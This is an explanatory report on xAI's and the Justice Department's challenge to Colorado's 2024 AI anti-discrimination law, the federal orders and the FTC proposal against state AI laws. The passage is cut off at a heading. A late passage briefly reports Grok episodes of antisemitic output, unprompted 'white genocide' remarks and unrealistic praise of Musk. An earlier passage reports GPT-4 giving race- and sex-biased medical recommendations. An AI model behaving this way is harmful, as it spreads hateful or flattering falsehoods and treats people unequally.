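# The xAI and Justice Department challenge to Colorado's AI law and the federal campaign against state AI laws

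## The Colorado law, the parties and the legal terms

On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, asked a federal court in Colorado to block a state law against discrimination by AI systems. The law, Senate Bill 24-205, was enacted in May 2024 and was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. On April 24 the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On April 27 the court granted a stay, which paused the case and, with the parties' agreement, enforcement of the law. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the 2024 law before it took effect. No court had ruled by then on whether the 2024 law was constitutional.

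### The parties

xAI builds large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and so to answer questions, and offers them under the name Grok. The public uses Grok as a chatbot, while businesses and government agencies buy versions that they can connect to their own files and software. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a Nevada company with its main office in Palo Alto, California, and none in Colorado.

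To challenge Colorado's law, xAI had to show that the law threatened it, so it had to argue that Grok was the kind of product the state meant to regulate. According to the complaint, recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés, and mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting. The complaint also discloses that xAI's terms for ordinary users forbid "high-stakes automated decisions" about credit, jobs, housing and the like, while its terms for business customers contain no express ban. xAI's exposure to the law therefore came mostly through its business customers.

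xAI sued Philip Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, in his official capacity. Plaintiffs challenging a state law usually sue the official who enforces it, because the Constitution largely bars private suits against states in federal court.

The United States intervened in xAI's lawsuit, meaning that it joined as a full party with its own claims. Two Justice Department divisions took part. The Civil Rights Division, under Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon, enforces federal anti-discrimination statutes. The Civil Division, under Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate, represents the government in most of its non-criminal litigation. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), quotes both officials. Dhillon accused Colorado of coercing companies into making products that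 advance a "radical, far left worldview", and Shumate called the law a threat to national and economic security.

### What the 2024 Colorado law required

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) set out to regulate AI only where it fed into a "consequential decision" about a person. The bill lists eight kinds of consequential decision, covering education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A decision counted if it materially affected whether a Colorado resident got one of these things, or its cost or terms.

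An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A system met the second test if its output merely assisted the decision and could change the outcome. Calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters were excluded, as were chatbots that answer questions under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. The exclusion ended if someone made the tool a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The same version of Grok could therefore be high-risk when a personnel office used it for such decisions, but fall outside most of the law when a student used it on a phone.

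The law imposed duties on two kinds of business operating in Colorado. A developer built an AI system, or deliberately changed one in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. A deployer used a high-risk system. One company could be both, though xAI describes itself as a developer only. Developers and deployers both had to use "reasonable care" to protect residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Under this standard, which is used in negligence law, a company had to take the precautions a sensible company would take but did not have to guarantee fair results. If it met the law's detailed requirements on documents and notices, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

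The lawsuit depends on what "algorithmic discrimination" meant. The statute applied the term wherever relying on an AI system led to "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group" because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included race, sex, religion, age, disability, veteran status, reproductive health and limited English proficiency. The word "impact" covered unintended harm. But "unlawful," read strictly, limited the term to differences that some other law already forbade, and the legislature did not specify which law.

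The definition also had exceptions. Companies could test their own systems for bias without the test counting as discrimination. They could also offer or use a high-risk system if their only aim was to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This second exception is the diversity exemption, and both xAI and the Justice Department based equal protection claims on it. Its wording covers widening a pool of candidates. It is less clear whether it would also have protected an employer that favored some members of the pool over others, and no court ruled on the question.

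Only the attorney general could enforce the law; private citizens could not sue under it. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection statute. FindLaw's text of that statute sets a civil penalty of "not more than twenty thousand dollars" per violation and counts each affected consumer or transaction as a separate violation. xAI's complaint omits the words "not more than". A company that failed to notify 500 job applicants could, in theory, have faced penalties of up to $10 million. A 2019 act raised the maximum from $2,000 per violation to $20,000, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protection Act*. A business had a defense if it found and fixed the problem itself, through testing, user feedback or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk.

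Another clause relevant to xAI's free speech claims provided that the law imposed no obligation that would adversely affect a person's rights, including freedom of speech under the First Amendment. This gives a company limited reassurance, because it still has to guess which of its duties the clause cancels.

### One job applicant

For example, a woman in Pueblo might apply for a bookkeeping job at a furniture chain with 200 employees. The chain ranks résumés with a program it bought from a software company and interviews only the applicants near the top. She is the consumer, the chain is the deployer and the software company is the developer. If the software company had built its program on Grok, xAI could have been a developer too.

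Most of the companies' work would have come before she applied. The software company would have had to give the chain a summary of the kinds of data behind the program, its known limits and discrimination risks, how it had been tested for them, and instructions for monitoring it in use. The software company would also have had to publish a general statement on its website. The chain would have needed a written risk-management program and an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, input data, performance and discrimination risks, and what the chain had done about those risks. It would have had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the software. The attorney general could have demanded to see these documents, but the applicant could not.

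Before the decision, the chain would have had to tell her that an AI system would play a substantial part in it, and give her a plain description of the system and someone to contact. If the chain turned her down, it would have had to give her the principal reasons, including how far the system had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where that data came from. She could have corrected a mistake, such as a wrong employment date. She could also have appealed, with a human reviewing the decision where that was technically feasible.

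Suppose the program gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in employment, so 60 of every 100 men reach the interview stage but only 40 of every 100 women. The chain notices this in the yearly review that the law required. If the gap amounted to algorithmic discrimination, the chain would have had 90 days to report it to the attorney general. Once the software company received a credible report from the chain, it would have had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other customer it knew to be using the program. The law would not have required anyone to tell the applicant about the discrimination. She could not have sued under the 2024 law, but she would have kept her rights under older employment law.

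A shop with fewer than 50 full-time employees would have been exempt from much of the preparatory paperwork if it did not train the system on its own data and met some other conditions. It would still have owed her reasonable care, the notice, the reasons and the appeal.

### The legal terms

A commentary from the think tank Brookings explains that American law forbids two broad forms of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Brookings describes a test in which researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, medical cases with the same symptoms but different patients. The model was less likely to recommend advanced imaging for Black patients than for white ones, and less likely to recommend stress tests for women with heart complaints than for men. Human cardiologists who judged the same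 case did not rate the stress test as significantly more important for one sex than the other. Since only the patient's identity had changed, this looks like disparate treatment, though a court would normally also ask what the people using the model intended.

Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than another, whatever the intent. The furniture chain's rule about employment gaps is an example. Unequal outcomes are not automatically illegal. According to *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a report by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy coalition that favors the doctrine, a system that produces them is lawful if it serves a substantial and important interest and no less discriminatory design is available. The exact test varies by statute. In employment, the practice must be job-related and necessary to the business, so the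 chain might have kept its rule by showing that long gaps predict poor bookkeeping and that no fairer measure would predict it equally well.

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". The clause binds governments and does not reach private employers directly, so a challenger to the 2024 law had to show that Colorado itself was causing discrimination, by requiring or licensing it. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a violation requires a discriminatory purpose, so a neutral state law does not violate the clause merely because it produces unequal results. Bans on disparate impact therefore come from statutes, and the Justice Department's suit raises the question of whether the Constitution limits how far a state statute can go in banning it.

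How hard a court looks at a law under equal protection depends on the line the law draws:

- Distinctions by race or national origin get strict scrutiny. The state must prove a compelling interest and show that the law is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail.
- Distinctions by sex get intermediate scrutiny: an important objective, and means substantially related to it.
- Most other distinctions, including those by age and disability, need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and most laws pass.

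Colorado's list of protected characteristics included some from each of the three levels of constitutional scrutiny. A recruiting tool that brought more veterans into the applicant pool would have faced a much weaker constitutional objection than one that expanded the pool by race, even though both relied on the same diversity exemption.

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one, or where federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state rules. Neither complaint in the Colorado case relied on preemption. Cooper and colleagues write of a possible federal effort "to preempt state AI laws through litigation", using the word loosely. A court that strikes down a state law under the equal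 protection clause applies the Constitution directly and needs no federal AI statute.

The last term, the dormant Commerce Clause, is the limit on state laws that burden interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that trade even where Congress has not acted. A state generally may not favor its own businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats both alike usually stands unless its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefit. xAI invoked this limit because the 2024 law protected any Colorado resident, while the company develops Grok elsewhere and sells it nationwide.

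### Doubts and delays, 2024 to 2026

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state senate, introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, less than a month before the session ended. The senate passed it 23 to 11 on May 3, and the house passed it 41 to 22 on May 8, according to the vote record in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Polis signed it on May 17.

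Governor Polis signed the bill "with reservations". Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) quotes his hope that it "furthers the conversation, especially at the national level". His signing statement, which xAI's complaint reproduces in part, warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation. Polis also objected to the core of the law. He wrote that statutes against discrimination "generally focus on prohibiting intentional discriminatory conduct", whereas this one regulated results "regardless of intent", and he urged legislators to reexamine that idea before the law took effect. The contrast is overdrawn, because federal employment law has recognized disparate impact since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Still, the passage helped the law's opponents. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door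 to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, a hostile commentary, remarked that the statement could have passed for a veto notice.

Within a month, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised changes in an open letter dated June 13, 2024 (State of Colorado, 2024). They proposed to narrow the definition of AI, to put the burden on developers instead of small companies that use other people's software, and to replace advance disclosure with investigation after the fact. They presented the law as a signal to Washington that states wanted a national framework. They did not propose to drop the aim of preventing discrimination.

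Agreement on the details was never reached, and the law was still unamended in May 2025, when Polis, Weiser, US Senator Michael Bennet, two members of the US House and the mayor of Denver asked the legislature to postpone it until January 2027. In August Weiser told an audience that the bill was "really problematic, it needs to be fixed". Polis called a special session that month. One bill, SB 25B-004, would originally have replaced most of the law with lighter rules on transparency, but the version that passed only delayed the law from February 1 to June 30, 2026. A separate proposal to clarify the anti-discrimination protections, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-008* (2025), did not become law.

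Governor Polis tried again in October 2025 with a working group. The AI Policy Working Group's draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), appeared in March 2026 and would have repealed and replaced the law. According to xAI, the draft dropped the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination and required narrower disclosures from developers. Polis was therefore backing away from the part of the law that xAI most disliked about three weeks before xAI sued.

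No legislator had introduced the draft by April 9, however, and the session had only about a month left. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) pointed out that xAI's complaint quoted the state's own leaders criticizing the law. Weiser had to defend a statute he had publicly called problematic. He had also said he would sue if the Trump administration used its December 2025 order against state AI laws to withhold federal money from Colorado.

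## Presidential orders, agency action and bills in Congress

The December 2025 order that Weiser was ready to challenge in court grew out of two earlier presidential orders. One set political conditions on the AI that federal agencies buy, and the other made it federal policy to oppose disparate-impact liability.

### The orders of April and July 2025

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under this July 2025 order, agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles:

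- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool whose answers do not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

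The order defines DEI but contains no general test for ideological bias. In AI, its definition of DEI covers distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how outputs represent race or sex, discriminating by race or sex, and incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Some of these faults are factual errors, as when an image generator gives Vikings the wrong race, one of the order's examples. But a model that accurately explains research on unconscious bias also arguably incorporates a listed concept. All three of the order's examples involve bias from the political left.

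Agencies enforce the principles through contracts. A vendor that violates the principles and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

All of this concerns procurement. The order binds no state, and it binds no AI company that does not sell to the federal government. The White House even wrote that Washington "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A buyer can be choosy in ways that a regulator cannot. Three advocacy groups that oppose federal control of AI outputs, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), accept that the order may well be lawful for models the government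 itself buys. (EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group.)

The July 2025 order did not mention disparate impact, which Trump had addressed in an order of April 23, 2025. The earlier order aimed "to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible, as quoted in the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. According to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact and to review pending cases that relied on the theory. It also directed the attorney general to repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, the federal law against race discrimination in programs that receive federal money. The Leadership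 Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical analysis, adds that the order pushed agencies to ask courts to lift consent decrees already won on the theory.

Another instruction required the attorney general to determine whether federal law preempts state disparate-impact laws, or whether those laws have constitutional defects that call for federal action. The instruction came a year before the Justice Department joined xAI's case.

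Workers can still sue under the disparate-impact rule in federal employment law, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991 and the April order could not repeal it. But the order made federal agencies less likely to enforce such rules, so states mattered more as public enforcers. A state law that made companies look for unequal results in AI decisions conflicted directly with federal policy.

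The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day as the July 2025 order, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work. It also called for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to revisit past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). The FTC acted on this in December 2025 by setting aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool. The order that Trump signed that month also covers grants, the FCC and the FTC.

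### What the December 2025 order directs

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. It opens with three complaints about state AI laws: that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups; that some laws require companies to "embed ideological bias within models"; and that some reach beyond the borders of the state that passed them. Colorado is the only state the order names, as an example of the second complaint.

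The White House warned that models might have to give "false results" to comply with Colorado's law, which it described as aimed at any "differential treatment or impact" that protected groups experience. That description omits the statute's word "unlawful". Read strictly, that word meant companies did not have to eliminate every difference between groups.

The phrase "false results" extends the July 2025 order's idea of truth from matters of record, such as whether the Founding Fathers were white, to predictions, such as a résumé score for someone who has not started the job. If the furniture chain's software stopped marking applicants down for gaps in employment, its scores would change, but they would become less accurate only if such gaps predicted poor bookkeeping. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF consider accuracy easy to define for a program that makes medical diagnoses,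 because someone can check the diagnosis. They consider it harder to define for a program that evaluates job applications, and incoherent as a measure of a language model's behavior as a whole. Researchers have tested how much accuracy, if any, a company loses by correcting for bias.

The December 2025 order could not strike down Colorado's law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, but not a president's instructions to federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts give effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice. A federal agency can displace state law through a binding regulation, but only within powers that Congress has given it. The order appears to reflect these limits, since it separately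 calls for legislation to preempt state laws and tells agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". Until Congress acts, the order relies on lawsuits, money and agency statements.

*The AI Litigation Task Force.* The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general needed no new power to do this, having already been in charge of most federal litigation, but the task force still has to persuade a judge. The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations, and it allows any other ground the attorney general considers sound. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force by memorandum on January 9, 2026. When the department joined xAI's case in April, it relied on equal protection rather than either of the suggested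 arguments.

*The Commerce Department's list.* The secretary of commerce had until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones and those the task force should consider challenging. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The statute cited as authority, 47 U.S.C. 902(b), sets out the department's functions in telecommunications policy. A state could lose money if its law was listed, though listing would not invalidate the law.

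It is unclear whether the department ever published the list. Twenty-one attorneys general and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote to the FTC about state AI laws at the end of July 2026, and neither mentioned the list. This is only weak evidence that it was not published, because they were commenting on an FTC proposal.

*Broadband money.* The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program is a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet service. By the same March deadline, the Commerce Department was to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment funds", broadly the money not needed to build networks. The order limits this to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which matters because Congress may attach conditions to grants, but an agency needs authority from Congress to add its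 own. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the conditions must also be unambiguous and related to the purpose of the money. To address a possible objection on relevance, the order requires the notice to describe how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects and the AI applications that depend on fast networks. A court might well find the connection between rural internet cables and a Colorado law on hiring software too weak.

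Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could qualify by signing an agreement not to enforce it while it received the money, which would suspend the law without a court finding it invalid.

The order directed the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order cites no statute for this. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and it would have to show that Congress also gave it authority over what AI developers disclose. The chairman has 90 days to open the proceeding after the Commerce Department publishes its list, so if the list was never published, the deadline never arrived.

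The order gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until March 11, 2026, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

| Tool | Legal basis | Deadline | Result as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Attorney general's power to conduct federal litigation | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; department joined xAI's case April 24 |
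| Commerce Department list of onerous laws | 47 U.S.C. 902(b) | March 11, 2026 | Publication unconfirmed |
| BEAD funding conditions | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f) | March 11, 2026 | Notice unconfirmed |
| Conditions on other grants | Each program's own statute | None | Use against a state unconfirmed |
| FCC disclosure standard | None cited in the order | 90 days after the Commerce list | Proceeding unconfirmed |
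| FTC policy statement | Section 5 of the FTC Act, 15 U.S.C. 45 | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1; no final version found |
| Proposal for a federal law | President's power to recommend legislation | None | White House framework published March 20 |

### The FTC's proposed policy statement

The FTC missed its deadline by almost four months. On July 1, 2026, after a 2–0 vote, it released its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and took comments until July 31. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's AI Act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" to serve the state's ideological objectives.

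The legal theory starts from ordinary advertising law. Since 1984 the commission has treated a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. The commission argues that AI companies have told the public that their systems aim for the best output possible within technical and resource limits. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), an advertising trade press article, lists some of the marketing the commission cites. Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI describes Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The commission also cites a figure that more than 90 percent of users do not fact-check AI answers further.

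If a company then secretly steers its system toward some other goal, the commission considers the customer deceived. This covers choices by the developer, such as training a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. It does not cover ordinary errors, including "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of their technical limits. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal prominently. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

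The commission applies the same reasoning to compliance with state law. If a developer changes its system's outputs to avoid liability for unequal results under a law like Colorado's but continues to advertise accuracy, the commission would consider this deceptive and would not accept compliance with the state law as a defense. The commission concedes that the FTC Act has no express preemption clause, but argues that a state law requiring deception "obviously conflicts" with the federal ban on deception and that the federal ban prevails.

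Lawyers disagree about how much of the FTC's proposal is new. The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes a significant new theory that extends deception law from claims about a product to the product's design. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* finds that, apart from its political language, the proposal does little more than repeat the familiar rule that companies may not make false claims about their chatbots. How much is new depends on what a company commits to when it advertises a product as accurate. If it commits to pursuing no goal other than accuracy, the FTC could review almost any design decision, but if it commits only to reasonable reliability, the proposal adds little to existing law.

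The argument for preemption is harder to sustain, partly because the FTC lets companies cure deception through disclosure. A state law conflicts with federal law when nobody can obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. The company that sells ranking software to the furniture chain could obey both Colorado and the FTC by adjusting its program to reduce discrimination against women and telling the chain it had done so. The chain might welcome the news, since it has to obey employment law itself. To argue obstruction, the FTC would have to show that Congress, in banning deception, also wanted AI outputs free of adjustments for discrimination, but the statute mentions neither AI outputs nor such adjustments.

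In a comment on the proposal for 21 attorneys general, including Weiser, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) doubted that anyone would be misled, arguing that most consumers expect the products they buy to comply with the law. The comment points out that developers already adjust outputs for many reasons, such as to stop models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. It also cites a 2023 federal settlement in which iTutorGroup paid $365,000 over a hiring tool that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. The attorneys general argue that selling such a tool for lawful hiring could itself be deceptive, because the customer would not be getting what the seller promised. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* makes a more basic objection, disputing the commission's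 premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

### Which Colorado law the FTC meant

By July 1, Colorado had repealed the 2024 law that Trump's order criticized and reenacted it in amended form. The attorneys general noted in a footnote that the commission repeatedly referred to the repealed version. In its own footnote, which PPC Land quotes, the commission acknowledged that Colorado had "materially revised" the law but maintained that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

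Whether it does depends on how one reads the liability provision in Colorado's 2026 law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), a legal commentary, says the original law imposed a broad duty to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts, while the new law explicitly allows AI companies to be held liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products. That liability could still give a developer a reason to adjust its outputs. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF read the provision more narrowly. They say it divides fault between companies in cases brought under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and that a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The rest of the law mostly requires documents for deployers and notices for consumers.

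On the narrower reading, the pressure to avoid discriminatory results comes mainly from Colorado's older civil rights laws, which applied to employers and lenders before they used AI. The FTC's theory would then extend well beyond AI statutes. Any state discrimination law could lead a developer to adjust a hiring tool, and under the FTC's reasoning an undisclosed adjustment could deceive the buyer regardless of which law prompted it. The commission would have to explain why a conflict with the FTC Act, passed in 1914, had not appeared earlier.

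### Objections from allies and opponents

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who share the administration's view of Colorado. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agree that state AI laws are becoming an unworkable patchwork and that Colorado overstepped. *Comments of the R Street Institute* (Purnell and Thierer, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,800 AI-related bills pending across the country, most of them in the states. Purnell and Thierer argue that developers cannot build fifty versions of the same model, so the strictest large state ends up setting the rules for everyone.

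But they accuse the FTC of repeating Colorado's mistake. They argue that a company has a First Amendment right to build an ideology into its model, and that a state regulates speech when it forces a company to do so. To enforce the policy, the FTC would have to decide whether a company's code and outputs matched its stated ideology. They ask whether video game makers would also have to declare their politics before a release. They expect future administrations to use the same power for their own ends, and would prefer the FTC to deal with state restraints on interstate commerce while Congress writes a national law.

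The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly welcomed the attention to state laws that affect speech but urged the commission to be restrained about its own powers.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF oppose the whole proposal. They argue that every useful language model reflects human judgments, so there is no neutral version to which the FTC could order a company to return. After its initial training, a model reproduces statistical patterns in text and is of little practical use. Developers then train it further, often by asking people which of several answers they prefer. For their First Amendment argument, the groups compare these judgments to editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as protected expression.

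The groups use newspapers to illustrate the danger. Most newspapers claim to report the truth, and readers rely on that claim. Under the FTC's logic, an agency could order a paper with an undisclosed slant to change its editing or print a prominent warning about its ideology. The groups argue that nobody would accept that as consumer protection. The comparison is strongest for chatbots that answer questions about politics or history. It is weaker for software that ranks job applicants, because its output is more like a business decision than an article. Colorado's law mainly concerned software of that kind.

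Governments can usually require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about a product, but the warning label would require a company to say that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy, which is a contested political claim. The three groups would accept some other disclosures, possibly including a model's system prompt, because a company could publish that existing document without characterizing its own views.

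Their case against preemption would stand even if a court rejected the free speech argument. An agency uses a policy statement to explain how it intends to use its powers, and the statement creates no legal duties. The FCC published a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and tried to enforce its principles against the cable company Comcast three years later. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010 because policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority".

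The only case the FTC cites on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), involved a very different kind of federal law. Michigan required interstate gas pipelines to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. The Supreme Court found the requirement preempted because Congress had given a federal commission comprehensive control over interstate gas rates and facilities. Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and gives the FTC no comparable control over AI. The attorneys general likewise conclude that Congress can preempt state law, and courts can find that it has done so, but the FTC cannot establish preemption by declaring it.

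The proposal could still affect companies even if it would not survive in court. An FTC investigation is expensive, and the commission concedes that the line marking bias "may be difficult to draw". A cautious developer might therefore drop a fairness adjustment that no court would have found deceptive. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also expect selective enforcement. They list episodes in which Grok produced antisemitic material, brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations and praised Musk unrealistically, and note that the FTC never investigated xAI over them. That inaction lends some support to their concern, though the episodes occurred before the commission proposed its policy.

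At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposed policy statement. No final version appears to have been issued since. Even a final version would only give the commission a legal theory to test in court, and a judge would not have to defer to it beyond the extent to which its reasoning was persuasive.

### Congress and state AI laws

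Congress can preempt state AI laws, a power the president and the FTC lack. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans reworked the ban into a condition on new broadband money, which Trump later tried to impose by executive order. On July 1, three weeks before the July 2025 order, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the condition. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill failed that December, shortly before Trump signed the December 2025 order.

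That order directed two of the president's advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. They were not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data center infrastructure matters, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order did not list discrimination among these exceptions, though it allowed others to be added.

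The White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026, as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but to let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection. The framework would also bar states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Depending on the wording, that could limit the provision of the 2026 Colorado law that holds developers responsible for some of their customers' discrimination.

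The framework is in tension with the FTC's later proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the framework would let Americans seek redress when federal agencies try to dictate the information that AI platforms provide. If the FTC ordered a developer to remove an "ideological" adjustment, the developer might make that complaint.

The framework is a set of recommendations and has no legal force. At the end of July 2026, the 21 attorneys general wrote that Congress had "yet to act" on the harms of AI. By early December, members had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most capable AI models: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. The news outlet Transformer compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each proposal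 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and all three would leave stronger state laws in force.

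## xAI's claims: free speech, interstate commerce and vagueness

With no federal statute to displace Colorado's law, xAI had to rely on the Constitution. Its 75-page complaint of April 9, 2026, makes six claims:

1. The duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination restricts and compels xAI's speech, which the First Amendment forbids.
2. The duty to disclose information about discrimination risks also compels speech.
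3. The law regulates transactions outside Colorado, contrary to the Commerce Clause and the equal sovereignty of the states.
4. The law burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits Colorado, and so fails the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*.
5. The law's terms are too vague to give fair notice, which violates due process.
6. The diversity exemption violates equal protection. This claim gave the Justice Department its opening to intervene.

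xAI asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and to bar Weiser permanently from enforcing it against xAI. It did not ask for an order protecting other companies.

These claims against Colorado are allegations, and no court has ruled on any of them. The closest ruling comes from California, where a judge considered xAI's speech and vagueness arguments against a different AI law.

### Would the law have covered Grok?

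Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a company can sue before anyone enforces a law if it plans to do something the law "arguably" forbids and faces a credible threat of enforcement. xAI pointed out that Weiser had not disclaimed any intention to enforce Colorado's law.

The duty of care covered only the risks of a high-risk system's "intended and contracted uses". Someone who uses the ordinary Grok app to pick a tenant breaks xAI's terms of service, so it would be hard to call that use intended or contracted.

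xAI said health care and legal companies use its business products to help make decisions, and financial companies use them to resolve cases, including whether a consumer gets a refund. It said it was also gaining customers who would use Grok for decisions about lending, insurance and housing. It named no private customer and described no actual decision about a Colorado resident.

This was probably enough for standing, which requires only that the law arguably apply. It would not have made Grok high-risk in every use.

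The standing argument was also in tension with the free speech claim. To establish standing, xAI had to present Grok as a tool that helps decide who gets a loan, but to win on free speech it had to present Grok as a speaker. Grok can be both, but the more lending decisions xAI documented to prove standing, the more Grok would have looked like underwriting software.

### Is building Grok a form of speech?

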